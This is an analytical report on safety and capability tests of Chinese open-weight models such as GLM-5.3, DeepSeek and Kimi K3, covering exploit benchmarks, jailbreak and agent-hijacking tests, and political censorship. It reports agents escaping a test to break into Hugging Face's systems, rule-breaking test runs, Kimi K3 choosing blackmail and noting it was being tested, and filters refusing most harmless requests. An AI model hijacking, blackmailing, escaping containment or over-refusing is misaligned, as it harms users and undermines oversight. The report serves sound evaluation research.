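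A grader that checks only the final answer gives these rule-breaking runs full marks. If testers disqualify them instead, the score combines the model's ability to find flaws with how well it follows instructions. Testers could make the results clearer by publishing the share of correct answers and the share of runs that broke the rules separately. Pogorelec doesn't report how often the violations occurred, so readers can't calculate a corrected score.

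ExploitBench is less vulnerable to this problem because its grader runs the submitted code and checks what it achieves, so a model can't pass by quoting the original program. A model could still recall an exploit published before its training ended, which is why the Japanese institute couldn't rule out memorisation. Z.ai removed the programs' version history from its CyberGym test and restricted internet access, which stops a model from looking up answers but not from remembering them.

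Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so GLM-5.3 is not unusual in doing so. Some closed models have broken rules much more seriously. A few weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's agents escaped from an ExploitGym test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### What the testers agree on

The best-supported finding is that GLM-5.3 writes exploits much better than GLM-5.2. Its ExploitBench score was 2.2 times as high in Z.ai's comparison and 2.5 times as high in Japan's. CAISI's September figure is 2.5 to 2.9 times as high as its July figures. Only Japan tested both models in the same published set-up, so its ratio is the most reliable.

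These three results come from tests on the same 41 flaws. If GLM-5.3 had memorised solutions to some of them, every tester would have measured the same inflated improvement. Irregular's private scenarios are a useful check on this, and GLM-5.3 did better on them than any open-weight model Irregular had tested before.

GLM-5.3 also ranked above the other open-weight models in CAISI's tests and on Epoch AI's hacking index. On that index, it matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's result suggests a shorter lag of about four months at writing exploits, since Mythos Preview came out in April. CAISI's July score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview also fits a rough tie between the two models, because GLM-5.3's scores are on either side of it. Both lags can be right, because a model may be closer to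 the frontier at writing exploits than at hacking in general.

The other findings have less support because each comes from a single source. Only Z.ai reported the CyberGym score, only Irregular reported the rule-breaking, and only Anthropic reported the bypass rates of 64% to 100%. Those rates are consistent with Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. An outsider could repeat Anthropic's safeguard tests on the public weights if Anthropic shared its prompts.

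The testers' interests seem to have affected their emphasis more than their measurements. Z.ai's reported ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 lies between the scores two government bodies reported. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found GLM-5.3 about as good at exploits as its own Mythos Preview.

They presented these similar abilities very differently. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that defenders could benefit too, but stressed that attackers could now use the model without meaningful safeguards. Japan's institute proposed that companies use such test results to help decide which flaws to fix first. For example, if a downloadable model has exploited a flaw, a company that runs the affected software and hasn't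 installed the fix could move that flaw up its list. The institute has not tested whether this improves those decisions.

None of the tests measured actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the lack of serious attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 weakened the case for banning open-weight models. But Blanco reports that the weights had been public for only a little over a month by then. Victims also often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used. The Japanese institute cites reports that attackers have already run open-weight models on cloud accounts they had taken over, though 日本時事新聞 doesn't name the models.

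## Safeguard tests and the deployments they describe

Safeguard tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm and whether an outsider can turn it against the person using it, whereas hacking tests measure what the model can do. CAISI ran both kinds of safeguard test on DeepSeek's models in 2025 and on GLM-5.2 in 2026, and the Chinese models mostly did worse than the American ones. But in 2026 the American models had their commercial filters on, while GLM-5.2 had none, so some of that year's gap may come from the filters.

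### How the tests work

Testers measure misuse by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it carries out. CAISI's hacking set for GLM-5.2 contains 30 requests, each with an openly malicious purpose. The purpose has to be explicit because a website's owner and a thief might both ask how to get past the site's login page. CAISI also repeated the requests using 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model.

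A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test but be useless. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models in *aiXamine* and found that a model can score 99.3 for safety while refusing a third of harmless questions. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

The other test is for agent hijacking, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes as an attack that hides malicious instructions in data an agent will read. For example, an assistant that sorts a company's email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward passwords to a stranger. CAISI's private test puts the agent in a simulated office with email, calendar entries and documents, and has four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks using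 one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, so that an attack that succeeded by chance on the first set wouldn't inflate the result. It also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model.

The jailbreak test covers attacks by the user that harm other people, while the hijacking test covers attacks that harm the user. A company that runs its own agents has good reason to add protection against hijacking, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model won't add a filter to block his own requests.

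Another AI model usually grades the answers. CAISI's graders check whether each answer fully complies with the request and measure how much relevant detail it contains, because an answer can accept the request but contain nothing useful. In biology, CAISI measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts as a safeguard failure.

Graders make mistakes, which matter most when few answers comply. If t is the true compliance rate, m the share of compliant answers the grader misses, and f the share of refusals it wrongly marks as compliant, then

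measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

Suppose m and f are both 5%. A model that truly complies 95% of the time would score 90.5%, and one that complies 2% of the time would score 6.8%. The gap is still large, but the ratio falls from about 48 to 13. Claims that one model is so many times worse than another are therefore less reliable than the underlying rates.

Deniz and colleagues scored all their tests with two graders and found near-perfect agreement, although two graders can make the same mistakes. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, found less agreement on a different question. He labeled 100 transcripts by hand for whether Kimi K3 had said it was being tested. One grader matched his labels 93% of the time and another 73%.

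### DeepSeek's results

DeepSeek's safeguards had a poor reputation before CAISI tested them. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak DeepSeek R1 with 50 harmful prompts in early 2025, and the model blocked none. SecurityWeek reported that the same attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% against the other models tested.

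That test showed that R1 was much weaker than o1, but not that it was the weakest model. With 50 prompts, the difference between 96% and 100% is two answers. If two equally weak models resisted two prompts in total, the same model would resist both about half the time.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation used another DeepSeek model, R1-0528. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

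Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow hidden malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents followed such instructions, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% would both be twelvefold gaps. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that, in one of the malicious tasks, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

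Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek V4 Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject. One of them had circulated publicly for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and still worked without changes.

A tester who had used only direct requests would have given V4 Pro a perfect score. Even a test with jailbreaks can miss the problem if it uses the wrong ones. Agarwal ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts on four models, with lower scores meaning safer answers. V4 Pro scored 0.032, the best of the four, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203, the worst. Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that would work on V4 Pro specifically, as a determined attacker would, so their result is the better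 guide to what one could get from the model.

### GLM-5.2's results

CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". The model refused most of the 30 malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten browser-exploit tasks from ExploitBench. The tasks don't state a malicious purpose, and security teams do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so it is debatable whether the model should have refused. The result does show that an attacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose can get help with an attack.

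Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. However, other tests had similar results. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from writing exploits in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI keeps these questions private, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the answers would be.

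GLM-5.2 did best in the hijacking tests, where none of the public attacks succeeded. CAISI's automated system found attacks that worked, but it needed more attempts than with the other open-weight models and fewer than with the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs per model. It is still the more informative of the two, because a developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that newer attacks adapted to a defence can easily beat systems that had reported no successful attacks.

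GLM-5.2's results can't be compared with the 94% for R1-0528, because CAISI changed both the requests and the way it chose jailbreaks. The newer DeepSeek and Kimi models are a fairer comparison because CAISI tested them alongside GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than those models against both jailbreaks and hijacking.

### A public hijacking contest

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

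The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 4.8%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 attempts on Opus 4.5, 14 on Kimi K2 and 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The best and worst models were both American, and the 17-fold gap between them was wider than the 12-fold gap CAISI had reported between DeepSeek and the leading American models. Country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack a model. The four open-weight models were generally weaker than the Claude and GPT families, but one of the four, Meta's SecAlign-70B, is American.

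The exact rates are less reliable than the broad pattern. Attackers could see the whole conversation before writing their hidden instructions, which real attackers rarely can. They also chose which models to attack, although the models' names were hidden. Most models ran with reasoning off, but Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had it on. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the contest, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without, so reasoning may have made it slightly more resistant. Several companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design the scenarios.

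### Whose deployment CAISI tested

CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models. It tested the American models' safeguards on the public versions, including any filters for particular subjects such as biology, but its capability tests used versions that the developers supplied without filters. Both choices are reasonable, but the results apply to different versions of the models.

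| Chinese models | American models | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without filters | Public versions with filters | The protection a user gets by self-hosting a Chinese model instead of buying an American service |
| Weights without filters | Filters off, trained refusals intact | How well each developer trained its model to refuse |
| Developer's own service | Developer's own service | The risk from each developer's app or API |

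CAISI's safeguard tests match the first row. They are useful to a company choosing between GPT-5.5 and a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. But such a company can add its own protection, such as a moderation model like Meta's Llama Guard that screens each request. CAISI's result describes a company that adds none, so it probably overstates the risk to a careful company, especially the risk of hijacking, which the company has a strong interest in preventing.

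For deliberate misuse, by contrast, tests that rely on prompts alone give a lower bound, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's trained refusals.

The comparison in the second row would be the fairest way to judge Z.ai's training, but CAISI didn't publish it. CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters, so it could have sent them the same malicious requests, if its agreements with the developers allowed it.

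In CAISI's capability tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench with their filters off and their trained refusals still in place. Trained refusals evidently didn't stop the American models from writing exploits either. If the public versions block that work, the filters probably do most of the blocking. In that case, GLM-5.2's failure to refuse results mostly from running it without a filter, and is weak evidence that Z.ai trained it worse.

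The same reasoning can't settle the biology results, because CAISI published no biology scores for the American models with their filters off. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude models has the same limitation, since Anthropic left Claude's safeguards on.

### The developer's own service

Tests of a model's weights can be a poor guide to how the developer's service behaves. The clearest evidence comes from Moonshot's models. Yong, Mahajan and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* in April 2026, and Agarwal audited the later Kimi K3 in August. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's filtered service and through Together, a third-party host that ran the official weights without a filter.

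| Measure | Moonshot's service | Together, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Chose blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users on "undermining control" topics | 7% | 95% |

Someone who tested Kimi K3 only through Moonshot's service would conclude that the model is far too cautious, because the service refused 70% of harmless requests. Agarwal attributes these refusals to Moonshot's filter, since most of the requests came back with an empty answer. The filter also blocked 93% of a set of biology exam questions. On Together, the model rarely refuses harmless requests but lets through about one unsafe request in seven.

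The blackmail and persuasion results are harder to interpret. Kimi K3 had its reasoning mode on at Moonshot and off at Together, so the filter may not explain the difference. In 91% of the blackmail runs at Together, Kimi K3's output also included a statement that it was being tested, so the model might behave differently with a real user. Agarwal worked alone, and nobody has repeated the audit.

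Moonshot's filter may not cover every subject. If the hosted version that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July had the same filter, the filter stopped ordinary biology questions but let through attacks on a browser.

DeepSeek's service seems to add much less protection. Struppek and colleagues' jailbreaks almost always worked through DeepSeek's official API. Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights would probably give similar results to testing the service, at least under those attacks. This may not be true of other developers, so a buyer needs to test the service it plans to use.

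### What American open-weight models add

A Chinese open-weight model and an American closed one differ in both the developer's country and how the model is released, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Adding an American open-weight model helps separate them, because testers can run it without filters, like the Chinese one.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, but that can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the evaluation that CAISI could have run in the same way as DeepSeek's.

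NIST's summary doesn't list a separate jailbreak rate for gpt-oss. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one, compared with 94% for R1-0528. In that case, missing filters can't explain DeepSeek's result, and OpenAI had trained its open-weight model to refuse much more reliably.

Other tests suggest this advantage has limits. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, found that gpt-oss-120b resisted single-message attacks relatively well, but concluded that no open-weight model was safe enough over longer conversations without extra controls.

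CAISI's July 2026 safeguard tests included no American open-weight model for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) partly fills that gap by comparing Beam, an open-weight model from the American developer Reflection AI, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and recent GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. According to Reflection, no open-weight model with one of the best available trade-offs between these two rates refused more harmful requests than Beam.

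Beam had an advantage because Reflection wrote the test and trained Beam with a grader that used a similar scoring system. Another developer's model might have done just as well with the same preparation. Beam also failed to answer almost one in five of the harmless requests.

Reflection's biology tests are more relevant to the GLM-5.2 results. Beam refused 4.9% of the time on 96 advanced research questions, and 11 of the other 12 open-weight models, including both American and Chinese ones, refused no more often. The questions had no stated harmful purpose, so they don't match CAISI's sensitive set. Still, the results suggest that open-weight models rarely refuse advanced biology questions, regardless of where the models were developed, and that filters may explain much of the gap CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and the American closed models.

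CAISI could check this by adding gpt-oss-120B or Beam to its next safeguard tests. If the American open-weight model answered about as many sensitive biology questions as GLM-5.2, the gap would mostly reflect how companies release their models. If it answered far fewer, Z.ai's training would be the more likely cause.

### Responsibility for deployments the developer did not choose

A developer could object that these tests make it responsible for other people's decisions. When a bank runs GLM-5.2 as a customer service chatbot, the bank, not Z.ai, decides whether to install a filter, has the logs and can shut the chatbot down. A test of bare weights also leaves out any protection Z.ai adds to its own service, while OpenAI's results get the full benefit of its filters.

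Holding developers responsible for every possible use also has a drawback. No open-weight model could pass a test that assumes someone has removed its refusals, so a government that applied such a test strictly would end open releases and their benefits. Hospitals, for instance, can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company.

The reply is that publishing the weights makes these deployments foreseeable. Z.ai has accepted much of this argument. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that malicious users can remove an open-weight model's safety features and pass the altered copy to many others, and that the developer can't see this happening or recall the model. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should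 set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because they can't rely on filters and monitoring afterwards.

The framework came out after GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it doesn't prove what Z.ai expected when it released those models. But Z.ai had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking skills, and the MIT licence it chose for GLM-5.3 Flash explicitly lets people modify and redistribute the model.

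The strength of the reply depends on what the user did. If a company downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it unmodified with Z.ai's recommended settings, Z.ai can hardly say it never chose that set-up, and CAISI's tests describe it fairly. A company may also train the model further on its own documents. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The company then shares the responsibility, since it can test the altered model before using it, but Z.ai can warn customers about the risk and publish instructions for testing.

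Someone who deliberately removes the model's refusals is mainly to blame for what follows. The existence of such people is still relevant to Z.ai's decision to publish, because Z.ai can't undo the release. Closed developers face jailbreaks too, but they can block a jailbreak when they learn about it. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

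Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of hardware limits this danger for the largest models, because only well-resourced groups can run and retrain them. This is true of retraining but less true of using the models, because people can rent access, as Agarwal did with an unfiltered Kimi K3 from Together.

Foreseeability is therefore a good reason to test bare weights and to count the results when deciding whether a release is safe. But those results don't measure Z.ai's app or the company's skill at training. CAISI could avoid this confusion by testing GLM-5.2 both as published and with a standard moderation filter that any company could install. The second result would show a self-hosting company how much of the gap it could close with such a filter.

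## Tests of political content and of behaviour in different languages

Chinese AI services must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). Political tests check whether Chinese models also avoid such content, or repeat official positions, when people use them abroad. As with safeguards, the result can depend on whether the tester runs the weights or uses the developer's service.

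### How CAISI scores political alignment

CAISI asks a model questions about China and compares each answer with a list of claims that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) makes on the subject. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average share of the listed claims that the model's answers endorse:

score = (1/N) × Σ(mᵢ / nᵢ).

N is the number of questions, nᵢ is the number of claims listed for question i, and mᵢ is the number of those claims that the answer endorses. A question about Taiwan with four listed claims would score 25% if the answer endorsed one of them.

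NIST's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did. The ratio doesn't show how often either group of models did so.

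CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model endorsed about 26% of the claims in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions and claims since its DeepSeek report, so it warned readers not to compare scores between the two reports. Scores within the December report can be compared because CAISI ran Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5, one of Alibaba's Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on the same expanded set.

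The score could miss some censorship. A flat refusal endorses nothing, so it would score zero, the same as a frank answer, unless CAISI's list also covers refusals. This would be a more serious problem for a model that mostly refuses, but it probably matters little for DeepSeek R1. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3% of them with stock praise for China or its government's position and refused 2.7% outright.

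CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five subjects, none of them political, so it doesn't show whether the newer model repeats fewer of these claims.

### Censorship in the weights and in the service

A developer can train political censorship into a model's weights or apply it through a filter on its own servers. Testers can tell the two apart by running the model themselves. If their copy censors an answer, and they have added no instructions that would cause this, the censorship comes from the weights. They can then measure how much the filter adds by sending the same questions to the developer's service, provided it runs the same version of the model.

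Testers who have only an API must infer whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study of moderation, sorts refusals into error messages, fixed messages and refusals that the model writes itself. Error messages and fixed messages suggest a filter. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned server errors to sensitive questions about Taiwan. Refusals that the model writes itself are harder to interpret, since some models refuse only because they don't recognise the politician in the question.

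The best evidence of censorship in a model's weights comes from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that the censorship persisted when they ran the model locally. Their 10,000 questions can't be used to measure how common it is, because they kept only questions that R1 had censored. They therefore also had another model write 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of them.

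Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) got a different result in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to R1 on DeepSeek's service, a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon, and six other models, then measured how far each model's answers differed from the rest. The answers from DeepSeek's service stood out, but those from Amazon's copy didn't. Neither stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American issues.

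If Amazon served R1's published weights unchanged, its copy should have shown the censorship that Naseh and colleagues found. The measure used may explain part of the conflict, since a model can repeat some official claims even if its answers overall differ little from other models' answers. Amazon's serving configuration may also have changed R1's behaviour. Whatever the cause, a third-party host is a poor substitute for self-hosting when the aim is to find out what is in the weights.

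Findings also differ on how much censorship appears in the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored at most 0.3% of the questions R1 had censored. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter version refused a wide range of subjects sensitive to the CCP, including protests and human rights. That study searched for subjects that this model refused, which may explain some of the difference. Neither result can substitute for the other or for a test of the full R1.

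Open weights also let researchers look for political training inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in both R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. To measure its effect on the models' answers, the researchers strengthened and weakened the feature while the models answered 30 questions, which they could not have done through an app.

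Differences between an app and its weights also occur outside China. Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked Meta's chatbot 50 questions on topics potentially sensitive to Meta. The chatbot's answers differed clearly from other models' answers, but the answers from Llama 4, the downloadable model behind the chatbot, did not.

For most businesses, the practical effect is probably small. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test of eight Chinese companies' models on questions about annual reports. The models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), mainly because the reports mentioned Chinese political leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 accounted for another 20 refusals, including six about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. A bank that analyses Chinese companies would still need a backup model for refused questions.

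### Versions retrained to remove censorship

Anyone who downloads a model can try to train the censorship out. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked R1-1776 all of their roughly 10,000 questions and found no censored answers.

Retraining R1 to answer political questions did not make its answers more accurate, however. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer most of the questions it had censored, then had two OpenAI models judge which version's answers were more factual. One chose the original R1's answers 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one example, the retrained model, R1-1776, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

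Quantization can also bring the censorship back. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 refused ten groups of CCP-sensitive topics at 8 bits and none at 16 bits. Perplexity had evaluated the 16-bit version but was serving customers the 8-bit one. It had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Evaluators therefore need to test a retrained model's political behaviour at the precision customers will use.

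Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove the Chinese government's viewpoints from its answers. The China Media Project, a research group, tested versions of DeepSeek's models altered to stop refusing questions, and found that their answers still steered readers towards the government's positions. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues extended the tests to models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this influence. The study, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is qualitative, so it shows that such answers occur but not how often.

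### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

Political training might also affect non-political tasks. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment on the full R1, run from the raw weights so that DeepSeek's filters couldn't interfere. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 versions of the instructions. Most versions named a customer or place irrelevant to the task, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

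R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and 19% of the time without such a description. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, a 43% increase, which CrowdStrike rounded up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

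The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the total of 30,250 requests suggests, because each description produced only 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 8.2 points or more about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so three or four of them should differ that much by luck. It didn't publish the rates for all the descriptions or say whether it had corrected for the number of comparisons.

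The baseline is also questionable because R1 may write worse code for industrial control systems wherever they are. CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for the same request without "based in Tibet".

An AI grader judged the code, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would shrink a real gap rather than create one. But a grader that could see the word "Uyghurs" might judge the code differently, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid such words from the grader.

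DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 had already written a detailed plan for the program before it refused. No separate filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has harmful effects on unrelated tasks. A simpler possibility is that irrelevant details in a prompt, political or not, make the model's code less secure. Publishing the rates of insecure code for the neutral customers on CrowdStrike's list, such as an American retailer, would help to decide between the two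 explanations.

### How the language of the question changes the answer

The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking's scores in Chinese and English shows that an English-only test can miss most of a model's political alignment. Language matters less for some other models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on over 100 prompts given to the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. These were the companies' own chatbots, so filters that work in any language may explain the result.

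Naseh and colleagues translated the questions that R1 had censored in English and put them to R1 again. It censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% by selection, so the experiment couldn't have shown that R1 censors more in Chinese than in English. The results do suggest that R1's political training carries over imperfectly to languages that may have received less attention.

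A comparison across languages also needs models from other countries, because Chinese-language questions make all models more cautious. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the developer's country made a bigger difference than the language. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the gap.

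Counting only refusals can miss a change in behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models more often deflected a request instead of openly refusing it when asked in Chinese. For example, a model asked to help organise a protest might reply with general remarks about social harmony, which a grader looking for phrases like "I can't help" would not count as a refusal.

Evaluators may also need to test models in languages other than Chinese. The think tank CEPA describes an audit of six models using seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results are reason enough for a newspaper using DeepSeek for Russian readers to test it in Russian.

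### Who writes the claims and who grades the answers

CAISI's score depends on its list of claims. According to NIST's summary, CAISI built some private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, but the summary doesn't identify who wrote the political questions or decided which claims were inaccurate. Some official claims are false, such as "Nobody died in the 1989 crackdown", while others, such as "Taiwan is part of China", are positions on a dispute over sovereignty. If the list contained both kinds, a model could get the same score for repeating a false claim about history as for taking a side in that dispute.

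Choosing suitable questions is also difficult. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the 1,156 prompts in an older public set on subjects sensitive to the CCP. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, such as help with hacking, so refusing them was not evidence of Chinese censorship. For their own set, they checked each prompt with three American models and removed such requests.

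CAISI reports no equivalent score for the claims of other governments. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) uses claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. The researchers asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting these claims and counted how often each model declined or removed the harmful claim. The rates ranged from 9.3% for a model from the French company Mistral to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so even a model from a developer based in a democracy can spread foreign propaganda.

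Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts that criticised China on factual grounds. Chinese models wrote these 55 to 78 percentage points less often than posts making comparable harmless claims. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the one exception, so not every Chinese model behaves like DeepSeek's. The researchers accessed all the models through OpenRouter, so hosts' filters may have caused part of the difference.

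Neither CAISI nor Quelle and colleagues tested claims promoted by the American government, so CAISI's fourfold ratio shows only that American models repeat fewer of China's official claims, not that they are more independent of governments in general. American models also do not share a single neutral viewpoint. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found that even the American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values.

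Some comparisons don't give both sides the same questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested Chinese models on ten false claims but Western models on only two of the ten, according to The Decoder. The test therefore doesn't show whether the Western models would have done as well on the other eight.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models without needing a list of claims. They sent each model the same political requests and changed only the setting, which was China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution can't explain this difference, because each model is compared with itself. Chinese models were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. CAISI could adopt the same design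 and apply it to American models with requests set in the United States.

The models used to grade answers may also be politically biased. Naseh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify censored answers, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum used models from OpenAI and Google. Quelle and colleagues used a Mistral model, which matched human labels 92.3% of the time and showed no obvious bias towards Mistral's own models, which did worst. Other studies could check for bias by having a Chinese model and bilingual readers grade a sample of the same answers.

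### What translated safety tests miss

Language also affects ordinary safety tests on subjects such as fraud and privacy. Most of these tests were first written in English, and translating them leaves out the ways Chinese speakers disguise a request. They may replace a sensitive word with one that sounds the same, spell it in Latin letters or break it up with symbols. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) built *CSSBench* around these disguises and ran it on ten small Chinese models. The models gave unsafe answers to between 31% and 47% of the harmful requests.

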